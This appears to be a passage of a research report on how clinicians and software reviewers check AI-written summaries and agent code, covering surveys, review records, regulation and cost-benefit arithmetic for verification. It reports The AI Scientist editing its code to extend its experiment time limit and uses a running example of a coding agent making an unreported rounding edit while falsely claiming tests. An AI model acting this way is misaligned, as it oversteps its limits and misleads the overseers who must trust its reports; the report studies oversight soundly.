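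Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three such prompts failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In another study, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked even better.

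The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers also gave a first estimate, and still did no better than GPT-4. The study had no comparison group that skipped this step, so it can't show whether the estimate helped. But it suggests that a first estimate does little to protect people who don't know the subject well enough to defend it.

Before opening the agent's report, the programmer on the billing team could write down which parts of the program a tax fix should touch and what evidence would convince her that it works, even though she has no solution of her own to commit to. That would take a minute or two. If the agent had changed a rounding file, the change would then conflict with her note, even if the report never mentioned it.

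### Why links don't expose missing facts

Links can help readers find false sentences in a summary, but not missing facts, because a missing fact has no sentence to link from. The invoicing report left out the rounding rule, so it would have had no link to the rule. If the report had not included the false claim about tests, every link would have supported what the report said, and the programmer would probably have merged the change with more confidence than if there had been no links.

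In the third Microsoft study, all 12 participants thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One said of its searches, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

Selected evidence has the same weakness, because a program that looks for passages similar to the answer is unlikely to find the ones the answer ignored. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, when the details were lists or summaries, people given three paragraphs appeared to do worse than people given the whole article, although the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also cite earlier work in which excerpts made people faster but more likely to miss important information. HANSEL left out about 14% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant, and it can't display a page that the agent never opened.

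If a summary mentions no reason for a patient to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug, there may be none or the model may have overlooked it, and the physician has to open the record to find out. The physicians in the heart failure study seem to have understood this risk. They relied on the summary alone only 28% of the time when checking for such a reason, compared with 83% of the time for questions about past heart procedures.

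A display can show what a summary leaves out only if it has a list that comes from somewhere other than the summary. Verma and colleagues used a fixed template of things that matter in heart failure, such as the patient's weight without excess fluid and how well the heart pumps. A display with a template can leave a heading visibly empty, so the reader knows to look for the missing information. But the template covers only what its designers thought of. The system also read only a few recent notes for each patient, so an empty heading might just mean that the information was in an older note.

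The requirements in the Microsoft displays also came from outside the account, because the researchers could derive them from the user's request. The display could therefore show that the agent had failed to find something. One participant ranked the specification first for this reason and felt that the other two displays had conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any." The yellow question mark in the third study also marked information as not found, which calls for a different response from the user than a contradiction does.

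A list of assumptions covers choices that the user never thought to specify. When Magentic-UI worked out what a family would pay at Seattle's children's museum, which lists all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that they lived in Washington State. For the Seattle Aquarium, where the user has to tick a box to claim residency, it consistently assumed that they did not. Someone reading either total would have no reason to suspect this, but they could correct "assumed the family is not resident in Washington" in seconds. Participants praised the lists, and two used them to find errors. *AI Watchdog* also mentions a data analysis tool that made results easier to verify and steer by breaking the work into goals and assumptions that users could edit.

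However, an agent can list only the assumptions it identifies as assumptions. If it classed the rounding edit as routine tidying, it would leave the edit off the list, and a list of two harmless assumptions would make the report look complete. Some participants in the third study worried about such omissions when they saw few assumptions or none.

Simple counts are harder to get wrong in this way. In one of the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, someone asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia, and the agent answered from memory without looking it up on a web page. Its answer may have been right, but a display showing zero pages of evidence would let the user see that the agent had checked nothing. For the invoicing bug, a display could mark the changed files that the agent's report doesn't mention, including the rounding file.

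## What happens in hospitals and software teams that already rely on AI-written summaries?

Clinicians estimate that they carefully check most, but not all, of what AI tools write for them. In mid-2025, public software projects merged more than half of their agents' pull requests without any human review. They now review agents' pull requests about as often as people's, though often the only reviewer is the person who gave the agent the task. The evidence comes mainly from surveys, interviews and the public records of software projects. It shows how people work under ordinary deadlines, which experiments can't, but it seldom shows whether their checking caught anything.

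### How much clinicians say they check

Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a large teaching hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2026. They invited 315 physicians, residents, nurses and public health specialists, and analysed 126 completed questionnaires. Of the respondents, 56 used a general AI tool at least once a week to draft, edit, summarise or translate clinical documents, and nearly nine in ten of these used ChatGPT. The weekly users most often used these tools for referral or discharge letters (79%) and discharge summaries (70%), which other clinicians rely on when they take over a patient's care.

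On the questionnaire, these regular users reported verifying an average of 70% of the AI's outputs line by line before adding them to the record, though their answers varied widely. They may still have skimmed and corrected some of the other 30%.

These clinicians knew that the tools made mistakes. Thirty-six of the 56 (64%) had seen at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if it had gone into the record. Almost three-quarters said they were concerned about factual errors, and the clinicians' average trust in the tools' accuracy was only 44 out of 100.

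People who trusted the tools more checked a smaller share of the outputs (a correlation of −0.31, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Those who had come across a serious error said they checked 74% of outputs on average, compared with 64% for those who had not. With only 56 people, the true gap could be from about 1 to 21 percentage points. This fits the laboratory finding that people check more after seeing an aid fail. But the cause could also run the other way, because people who check more have more chances to find an error, and people who check little may keep trusting a tool because they haven't noticed its mistakes.

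Stoiacovici and colleagues say that their survey can't distinguish sensible choices about what to check from complacency. One clinician might check every discharge summary and skim the information leaflets, while another might check everything until the ward gets busy. Both could truthfully answer 70%. To tell whether a clinician was being sensible or complacent, researchers would have to know which documents the clinician skipped and how many errors those documents contained.

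The 70% is also the clinicians' own estimate. They have a reason to report a high number, and like the pilots in the false fire experiment, they may misremember what they checked. The true share of outputs that get a careful check is therefore probably lower than 70%.

Checking may also use up some of the time the tools save. Regular users estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day on documentation. But after the researchers weighted the groups to make them comparable, regular users did not report a significantly lower documentation burden than everyone else. The comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

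### A discharge summary without the reasons

A clinician can check every line of a summary and still miss what it leaves out. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, analysed discussions among health workers on Reddit. In one, a clinician in inpatient rehabilitation described an AI-generated discharge summary that had arrived with a patient from another hospital. The summary was well written and listed the drugs the hospital had started. But it gave no reason for an unusual combination of painkillers or for the dose of an anticonvulsant, and it left out whether the patient had had a seizure and whether anyone planned to lower the dose. The clinician could already see the drugs in the medication record and needed to know why the patient had been taking them.

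Every statement in that summary may have been true, but the reasons were missing. The clinician who received the summary had to look for them in the source records, though someone at the hospital could have added them before sending it. If the notes didn't give the reasons either, only the people who had treated the patient could supply them. Another contributor remarked that a generated summary can be no better than the notes it draws on.

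This is thin evidence. Only seven of the 64 discussions that Atiku and colleagues kept dealt mainly with AI in documentation or communication, and the point about missing reasons rests mostly on this one. The researchers also could not confirm who the contributors were. Doctors' own summaries can leave out reasons too, and the study did not compare them with AI-written ones.

Other contributors explained why they kept using AI summaries. One clinician always read the summary, checked the details of consultations and added what was missing, but still estimated that the tool had at least halved the time spent. An anaesthetist often had only minutes to review the long records of children needing urgent procedures, and used the summary as a starting point. Several people said the tool was useful because it linked each statement to its source note. The physicians in the heart failure study, whose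 summaries had no such links, had asked for something similar.

One physician stopped using AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Every draft still needed editing, and the physician had used note-writing to organise and check their own thinking. Comparing the scribe's note with the consultation would not detect the loss of that chance to think, because the note might be accurate.

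Some contributors predicted that managers would fill any time saved with more patients, although clinicians would still have to check the summaries. Nobody described this happening.

### Who reviews an agent's code

Software projects keep better records of checking than hospitals do, because a public pull request shows who commented on it and who approved it. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used these records to follow agent-written pull requests on GitHub, a website where developers share and review code. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for pull requests written by people.

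That looks like teams becoming more careful, but other measures are less reassuring. Projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's and discussed them less, even after accounting for size. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, only the developer who had started the agent examined the change. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

It isn't clear whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. She didn't write the code, so she may notice things its author would not. But she chose the task, wants it finished and has probably already read the agent's report. Agarwal and colleagues found that whether agents' pull requests seem to get more or less independent review than people's depends entirely on whether developers like her are counted as independent. For the invoicing bug, having a separate reviewer could matter a great deal,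 because the colleague who knows how the accountant reconciles totals may not be the one who asked for the fix.

Yu and colleagues, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found the opposite trend. Individual reviewers relaxed over time, approving more and commenting less. Both findings could be true if more pull requests now get a reviewer but each reviewer does less. Neither study can show whether reviewers read the code or only the agent's description, which has a serious mismatch with the code in perhaps 3% or 4% of cases.

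Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite two more studies of these records. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review. Among the rest, AI agents write a substantial part of the reviews, and people often steer the agent instead of examining its code independently. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with code written by people. The AI-generated code may have had more faults, or reviewers may have found it easier to request another round because an agent responds to every comment immediately.

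### More code than people can read

Agents can produce code much faster than people can review it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites interviews by Lyu and colleagues in which one developer said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Another said this pace had created a backlog of pull requests.

In the code review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers working alone took an average of 42 minutes per program, and the longest program had 528 lines. Even if every program had been that long, they would have read only about 750 lines an hour. At that speed, 10,000 lines would take roughly 13 hours and 20,000 lines roughly 27. Some of the 20,000 lines will be routine and won't need study, but someone has to decide which ones.

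Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people from 31 countries who had experience reviewing code. Of these, 78% said that the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. These figures may be too high for software teams in general, because some invitations went to projects already known to receive pull requests from AI agents, and people who feel overloaded may be more willing to answer the survey.

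Rahman and colleagues also asked reviewers how likely they would be to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation if the automatic tests passed. This table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for five of those kinds.

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Restructuring that claims not to change behaviour | 52% | 20% |
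| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The differences may be exaggerated, because the question about AI-written changes always came second and specifically mentioned further *human* explanation. Still, the largest drop is for a kind of change whose main risk is a false claim. An agent that described its rounding edit as "minor cleanup in money helpers" would be making such a claim, and the tests would pass. If reviewers act as they say they would, most would ask for an explanation of that edit.

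Reviewers also use the agent's description to decide whether to look at the code at all. The most common reason for postponing or skipping an AI-written pull request, chosen by 65% of respondents, was a vague or generic description. Skipping these is a sensible way to screen out careless submissions, but it favours agents that write specific, confident descriptions, whether or not those descriptions are true. The invoicing report would have passed this screen because it named the bug and mentioned tests.

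Among reviewers who had changed how they work, most said they now checked more actively, for example by running the code themselves or trying unusual cases. One now examined new tests closely instead of glancing over them, because AI can quickly produce many tests that look thorough but miss important cases. A few used an AI reviewer first so that people could concentrate on design and risk. These are the reviewers' own descriptions, and it is hard to know how typical they are given that projects merge agents' work so much faster than people's.

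Leaving code unread may also make later work harder. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete an initial task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. When they later had to extend the program without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared.

### Trusting the plan

Some developers try to reduce the reviewing at the end by putting more effort into planning. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers concentrated their supervision in the planning stage. Some had the agent interview them about missing details, or compared plans from several agents to see where they differed. They wrote down what the agent should not do as well as what it should, and kept the plan visible while the agent worked. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval*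 (2026), 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. For changes to critical code, such as code that affects security, 65% wanted the agent to check in with them first.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits before a run, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. But they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight and took shortcuts, such as treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) report from the same interviews that developers also treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

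Even a good plan can't show what the agent will do, because it is written before the work. For the invoicing bug, the agent might have proposed correcting the tax function, adding tests for discounted invoices and running the full set of tests, and the programmer would have had good reason to approve. But the finished work has no new tests and an extra edit to the rounding rule, and she would miss both differences if she assumed the agent had followed the plan.

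She could find both problems by comparing the plan with the diff at the end. An approved plan therefore helps supervisors check the diff, but it can do harm if they rely on it instead of reading the diff.

Passi and Singh give a real example of an agent departing from its rules. The company Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research, and limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The plan "run the experiment and report the results" would have been accurate, but someone reading it would not have learned that the system might try to change its time limit.

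### A laboratory that checks the method

The laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork examines agents' work more thoroughly than most supervisors can. Its biologists and computer scientists give agents ordinary research tasks, such as running an analysis, drawing a plot or updating a file of results, to test whether the agents can complete them in a way that scientists would accept. They run the agents under fixed conditions and examine the outputs, traces and logs afterwards instead of watching continuously. On closer review, they found that some apparently finished work depended on a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference.

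Passi and Singh distinguish a scientific method, which is an agreed way of doing something that others can repeat or challenge, from an agent's working, which is whatever the agent happened to do. Long before AI, research summaries left out details of how the work was done. When researchers write that they "cleaned the data", the phrase may cover many decisions about which measurements counted as errors. Researchers who made those decisions themselves can explain them if asked, but if an agent made them, the scientist named on the paper may not know about them.

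The laboratory team has unusual advantages because it designs the tasks, sets the success criteria in advance and can rerun each task. Its job is to evaluate agents, so reading the logs is part of the work. Supervisors elsewhere usually have one result to judge, no agreed answer to compare it with, and other work to do. The fieldwork shows what a proper check can involve, but not how often agents' work would fail one.

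### What the rules ask of the person who signs

The rules for AI scribes rely mostly on the clinician who approves the note. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents in English relevant to the use of AI scribes, 13 of which deal with them directly. These 13 generally treat a scribe's note as a draft until a clinician has reviewed it.

| Organisation | What it requires or warns about |
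|---|---|
| Australasian Institute of Digital Health | The clinician must confirm that the note is "true, accurate, and complete" |
| Ontario's privacy commissioner | Someone must review the note before it enters the record, and the software should flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure |
| Shared Health Manitoba | The note should carry a label naming the scribe that generated it |
| Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care | The clinician remains responsible for accuracy, and scribes can invent diagnoses or omit treatment steps |
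| Hywel Dda University Health Board, in Wales | A scribe can turn "does" into "does not" |
| NHS England | Clinicians may rely on the tool too much |

The documents are much clearer about who must check the notes than about how. Some name the errors to look for, but Atiku found that they vary on how much time the clinician should have and what evidence of a review is needed. A clinician could satisfy most of them by reading the note and finding it plausible, which is a weak check. Ideally, the clinician would compare the note with the consultation itself, but unless the tool keeps a transcript, they have to rely on memory.

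The errors can also change. An English regional health technology centre found errors in the summaries from every AI scribe it tested, and found that accuracy varied over time because suppliers kept updating their software. A clinician who has learned which mistakes a scribe tends to make may look for the wrong ones after an update.

The European Union's AI Act addresses over-reliance more directly. According to Atiku and colleagues, Article 14 requires the people assigned to oversee high-risk AI systems to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias and be able to interpret the system's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or interrupt the system where appropriate. These duties are not yet in force because the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's article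 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Even then, Article 14 will not cover much of the AI-written text in hospitals. A tool that writes clinical text counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale, but not just because it writes such text. Stoiacovici and colleagues add that the Act doesn't govern clinicians' informal use of consumer chatbots. Most of the regular users in their survey were using chatbots this way, and only about one in five respondents knew of any institutional guidance on using these tools.

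People also find it hard to stay alert to automation bias just because they are told to. Research on pilots and plant operators found that instructions and training can reduce this bias but do not remove it. A law can more easily require the other conditions, such as access to the information needed to interpret an output and the power to reject it.

Software projects have started to write similar rules. Rahman and colleagues cite Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed contributions made with AI, 51% required people to disclose its use and 74% required human involvement. Some projects hold the person who submits AI-written code responsible for understanding, testing and maintaining it.

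### What a signature proves

A signature shows who has accepted responsibility for a note or a code change, but not how long that person spent on it. Atiku coined the term "drafting fiction" for the way official guidance treats AI output as provisional until a clinician approves it but only partly specifies the work needed to turn it into a reliable record. One English hospital trust tells patients in a leaflet that clinicians will "always review the notes". The Romanian figures come from another country and mostly concern general chatbots, but they are a reason to doubt that this always happens.

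The strongest criticism is that the person who signs may be unable to check properly. Atiku and colleagues call this "oversight asymmetry", where someone has to verify an AI's output without enough time, knowledge or authority. Passi and Singh warn that such people can become "moral crumple zones", better placed to take the blame for a failure than to prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies tell users to check AI output but give them almost no means of doing so. They also repeat Bainbridge's warning about lost skills, but say the evidence for it in AI agents is still emerging.

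This agreement is less independent than it looks, because one researcher wrote or co-wrote both papers on clinical documentation and another worked on all three publications about agents. None of these publications tested whether people catch more errors when they have more time or authority. The general criticism doesn't depend on such a test, though, because an organisation that counts signatures as evidence that its notes are accurate can't tell careful approval from automatic approval.

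There is still a good case for requiring a signature. The clinician in the rehabilitation unit needed someone at the other hospital who could explain the anticonvulsant dose. A signature at least gives the clinician a person to call, and a signer who expects such calls has a reason to find out the answer before signing. Similarly, 42% of software reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey wanted evidence that a known person would maintain AI-written code before they would begin reviewing it.

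A required approval also gives someone a chance to catch a mistake. In the Romanian survey, 36 of the 56 regular users had found a potentially harmful error in an AI's text. We don't know how many errors they missed, but a system that put drafts straight into the record would have given them no chance to correct the ones they saw. Ontario's version makes the review harder to skip, because the software should not share a note until someone has reviewed it, but it can't ensure that the reviewer reads the note carefully.

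Signing may also make some people more careful. But in the experiments with pilots, those who felt accountable checked better, while telling pilots they were accountable was not linked to better checking. A routine signature probably does little to make people feel accountable.

Organisations could keep requiring a signature and collect better evidence of checking. Stoiacovici and colleagues suggest having independent reviewers compare finished documents with the source records, to see whether clinicians who say they check leave fewer errors. Atiku wants guidance to define a reasonable check and set aside time for it.

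The signer also needs a way to get recurring errors fixed. Atiku and colleagues point out that clinicians can usually correct a particular note but may have no say over the tool that produced it. If an AI scribe keeps leaving out the reasons for a drug's dose, a clinician may add them back every day without anyone at the hospital or the supplier learning of the problem. Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend an easy way to report such errors, so that the hospital can see patterns that no individual signer would notice.

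## When is it reasonable to accept a summary unchecked, and how much should be checked?

It is reasonable to accept a summary unchecked when the time needed to check it is worth more than catching the errors the check would probably find. A clinician who reads every discharge summary closely and skims the information leaflets may be making that choice well. To be certain, she would have to know how often the summaries are wrong, what share of the errors she notices, how much harm a missed error does, and how valuable her time is. Hardly anyone knows all four. The share she notices is especially hard for her to judge, since programmers who missed an agent's silent defects were nearly as confident as those who fixed them.

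### Is rare checking a fault?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) challenged how researchers used the word "complacency", arguing that a missed failure does not prove it. An operator with several jobs and one machine that almost never fails would waste attention by watching that machine all the time. The best policy is to look at it occasionally, and an operator who does so will sometimes miss a failure that happens between looks. To show complacency, an investigator has to work out how often an ideal operator would have looked, then show that this one looked less. Otherwise, calling the operator complacent blames them for something that "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, Aerossurance's article on how accident investigators use the term).

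*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models how people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and identifies the one with the lowest penalty. When the researchers applied it to data from earlier experiments, people with constantly reliable automation had higher penalties than other participants, which is consistent with complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

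Researchers who study automation bias reply that how often people look at the evidence is only part of the problem. People can look at it without taking it in, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did with the warning on their GPS screen. Bahner and colleagues also partly met Moray and Inagaki's standard by comparing what people opened with what a full check required. Moray and Inagaki could still object that fully checking every diagnosis is not the best policy if the aid is nearly always right.

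A person can also check as often as her estimate of the risk warrants, but be badly wrong about the risk. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a railway line near Doncaster, England, in May 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from a job while trains were still running. Nothing had happened, so they did it again after lunch. One of the AI users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues reasoned similarly: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

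In a 2012 paper discussed by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones suggests dropping the word "complacency" and asking whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. The question is also useful for supervisors of AI systems, because someone who hasn't seen the risk needs better information about errors, while someone who has accepted it may be right to do so.

### People check more when checking is cheap

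If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, they should over-rely on AI less when checking becomes easier or more rewarding. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five online experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The researchers set the AI to be right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in a pilot.

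Some participants also saw an explanation, usually the suggested path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Bigger mazes, with only a suggestion | It rose |
| Added a highlighted path | It fell in the largest mazes (50 × 50 squares), with no clear change in smaller ones |
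| Wrote the path out ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it | It was higher, and about the same as with no explanation |
| Coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall | It fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version |
| Paid 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent | It fell |

A highlighted path saves little effort in a small maze, which a person can solve at a glance, but a lot in a large one. In the last experiment, participants could give up some of their pay to see a path. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

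These results are good evidence that over-reliance is partly a choice. They are weaker evidence about agents' reports, because the error was visible in every wrong maze explanation, while an agent's explanation of a wrong answer often makes the answer look right. The participants also never had more than 50 cents at stake on a maze, and some enjoyed the puzzles.

Later tests of rewards are less encouraging. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for an AI's advice less often when money depended on their answers. But access to the advice lowered the share of correct answers whether or not money was at stake, and people almost stopped saying that they didn't know. Bonuses also did little to help the fact-checkers who saw an AI's reasoning and verdict, or the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers.

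These findings fit together if a reward makes people try harder but effort helps only when they have a good way to find the error. Anyone can follow a line through a maze, but a freelancer reading about contract law may try harder and become more convinced of the wrong answer. Pay may also have to make up for lost interest in the work. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) cites research in which working with an AI often improved performance but could undermine motivation.

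### The rule for one check

The four figures combine into a simple rule. A check is worth making when

chance of an error × detection rate × loss if the error gets through > cost of the check

Suppose an AI reviewer has cleared a change to the billing program, and about 1.2% of the changes it clears are faulty, as in the earlier example of 1,000 changes. A faulty change costs the firm $2,000 in refunds and phone calls. The programmer can check the change in ten minutes, at a cost of $10, and she catches half of the faults. (These numbers are invented.) The check saves an average of 0.012 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $12, which is more than it costs, so she should make it.

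If she catches only 30% of the faults, the same check is worth $7.20, which is less than her time costs, so she should not make it. She needs a better check, such as running a discounted invoice through the program instead of rereading the diff, so that she doesn't have to keep accepting such changes unread. At these figures, a ten-minute check is worth making once it catches about 42% of the faults. A check that catches 30% would also be worth making if it took no more than about seven minutes.

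Whether full review is worthwhile for a category of work depends partly on how much checking costs compared with doing the work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI tools in regulated firms, argues that a tool pays for itself even with full review if checking costs much less than producing the output, as when the AI copies fields out of documents. When checking takes nearly as much thought as making the decision, full review uses up the savings.

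A team can use the same arithmetic to decide how thorough a check should be. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a version for chains of AI agents, in which each increase in thoroughness must be worth its extra cost. If a half-hour check costs $30 and catches 80% of faults, the extra $20 over the ten-minute check catches another 30% of faults. That is worth only $7.20 on a $2,000 change but $36 on a $10,000 change, where the longer check makes sense. Returns usually shrink as a check gets deeper. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reasons that early checking finds the obvious errors, while later checking takes more effort, such as redoing a calculation or consulting an expert.

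The detection rate has to cover all the errors that matter, including those the check can't catch. If half of the faulty changes involve something the report left out, and the programmer only traces the report's claims back to the records, she might catch half of the false claims and none of the omissions. Her overall detection rate would be 25%, and the $12 check would be worth $6.

The rule needs a correction at very high stakes. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) considers an AI agent that must decide whether to act on a stored memory, verify it first, or not act. It proves that an imperfect check can be worth making only in a middle range of stakes. In the billing example, suppose the firm can have a person redo the change correctly for $200. If the ten-minute check finds nothing, the chance of a fault drops from 1.2% to about 0.6%. If a fault would cost $50,000, accepting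 the change still carries an expected loss of about $300, so the firm should pay the $200 whatever the check finds, and the $10 check is wasted. If a fault would cost less than $200, redoing the change isn't worth it even when the check finds a fault. Allowing for its own cost, the check is worth making only if a fault would cost between about $1,900 and $31,500.

The person who does the checking may also not be the one who bears the loss from an error. The programmer spends the ten minutes, but the loss falls on the firm and its customers. If her manager judges her by how many changes she merges, skipping the check may be sensible for her but bad for the firm. That would change if the firm gave her time to check, but not if it only reminded her to be careful.

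### Estimating the error rate from a sample

The 1.2% in the example is invented. A real team would have to measure its own error rate, usually by checking a random sample of the summaries it would otherwise accept. The sample has to be random because checking only odd-looking summaries wouldn't show how often the others are wrong.

Suppose the programmer checks 300 randomly chosen changes, finds no errors, and would have noticed any there were. If 1% of all changes were faulty, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. She can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean checks, so 100 clean checks give a limit of about 3%. Very small samples need the exact calculation. After one clean check, comparable to the track workers' one uneventful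 walk near Doncaster, the limit is 95%.

If the programmer notices only half of the errors, a true error rate of 2% looks to her like 1%, so 300 checks that find no errors put the true rate below about 2%. That isn't low enough to justify skipping the $10 check, which at this detection rate pays for itself whenever more than 1% of changes are faulty. For that, she would need about 600 checks that find no errors, which would cost $6,000. If 1.2% of changes were faulty, checking would still be worthwhile, but 300 checks would find no errors about one time in six.

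Sampling is also slow. If the AI reviewer clears 865 changes a month and the programmer checks one in 20, she checks about 43 a month and needs seven months to reach 300 checks. By then the agent may be a different model. After an update, a team should trust old samples less and check more changes for a while.

A team that decides checking everything isn't worthwhile still has to check a sample. The errors these checks catch may not justify the effort, but without any checks the team would not notice if the error rate rose.

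### Planting errors to measure detection

When errors are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to show what share the checker catches. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so if the checker missed one, the measured detection rate would fall from 100% to 50%.

Supervisors can estimate how many errors a checker misses by planting known errors among the ordinary work. If she finds eight of 20 planted errors, her detection rate on those is 40%. If she also finds 12 real errors in the same batch, they are presumably about 40% of the real ones, so the batch contained about 30 and she missed about 18. This estimate is rough with only 20 planted errors, because finding eight is consistent with a true detection rate from about 19% to 64%, which would put the number of real errors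 between about 19 and 63.

The method also depends on the planted errors being as hard to find as the real ones. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people fixed the billing defect, but almost nobody fixed the one that merged back-to-back classes. Depending on which kind of error a team planted, it would conclude that its checkers catch most errors or almost none.

Invented errors will probably be too easy to catch, because people can only plant mistakes they can think of. Real errors that a checker once missed are better to plant, though they may be harder to catch than average. A team can also measure how well checkers notice missing facts by deleting the sentence about the rounding edit from an honest report and seeing whether the checker still finds the edit.

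Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and make sure none of them gets into use. For patients' records, that means planting errors only in copies.

Airports routinely plant errors using Threat Image Projection, a feature of many X-ray machines that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' real bags. The screener reacts as if the threat were real, and the machine then shows that the image was a test. Supervisors can therefore measure detection rates during ordinary work, and screeners get feedback that they would otherwise almost never get, because real bombs are so rare.

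### People miss rare errors more often

Rare errors are harder to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Trained screeners show the same pattern. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013), 125 new screeners searched simulated bags. They detected threats better when half of the bags contained one than when at most 5% did. After a block of bags with many threats and immediate feedback, they also did better when threats became rare again.

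Searching an image takes seconds and reading an agent's report takes minutes, so the effect may differ in size for reports. But if it exists there, the detection rates from experiments on AI-written accounts are higher than we should expect in ordinary work. About 30% of the details were wrong in the experiment on threatened animals, and the agent's answer was wrong in half of the HANSEL tasks. A supervisor whose agent is wrong 1% of the time has much less reason to expect an error in any given report.

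Better agents would then make checking less valuable, because errors would be rarer and people would catch a smaller share of them. In the billing example, if the detection rate falls from 50% to 30%, the check is no longer worth its $10 cost, even if the error rate stays at 1.2%.

Planted errors may counter this, because the checker then sees errors more often. If the programmer gets one planted error for every ten real changes, the extra checking costs about $1 per real change. If the planting keeps her detection rate at 50% instead of 30%, it adds $4.80 to the value of each check. But a detection rate measured with planted errors applies only while the planting continues.

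### What the arithmetic leaves out

A sample reveals little about rare disasters. Suppose one change in 10,000 would cost the firm $1 million. A sample of 300 changes has a 97% chance of containing none of these errors. Yet a $10 check that catches half of them would save an average of $50 per change. A small firm should check even more than this average suggests, because one such loss could put it out of business.

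Checking a sample won't catch some errors. If the programmer samples merged changes, she won't see problems that the agent noticed and left alone, such as the password problem in Django. If nobody on the team knows that the accountant reconciles totals to the cent, the rounding edit will pass every check. Errors also cluster, so an agent that handles ordinary months well may fail on the year-end invoices, which a sample from March wouldn't include.

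The loss is often harder to estimate than the error rate. A firm can add up refunds, but a discharge summary that leaves out the reason for a drug's dose may waste ten minutes of the next clinician's time or harm the patient, and the hospital that wrote it may never find out. Even when estimates of the loss differ by a factor of ten, the supervisor can calculate how large the loss must be to justify the check. For the $10 check that catches half of the faults, it is about $1,700. Judging whether an error could plausibly cost more than that is easier than estimating how much it would cost.

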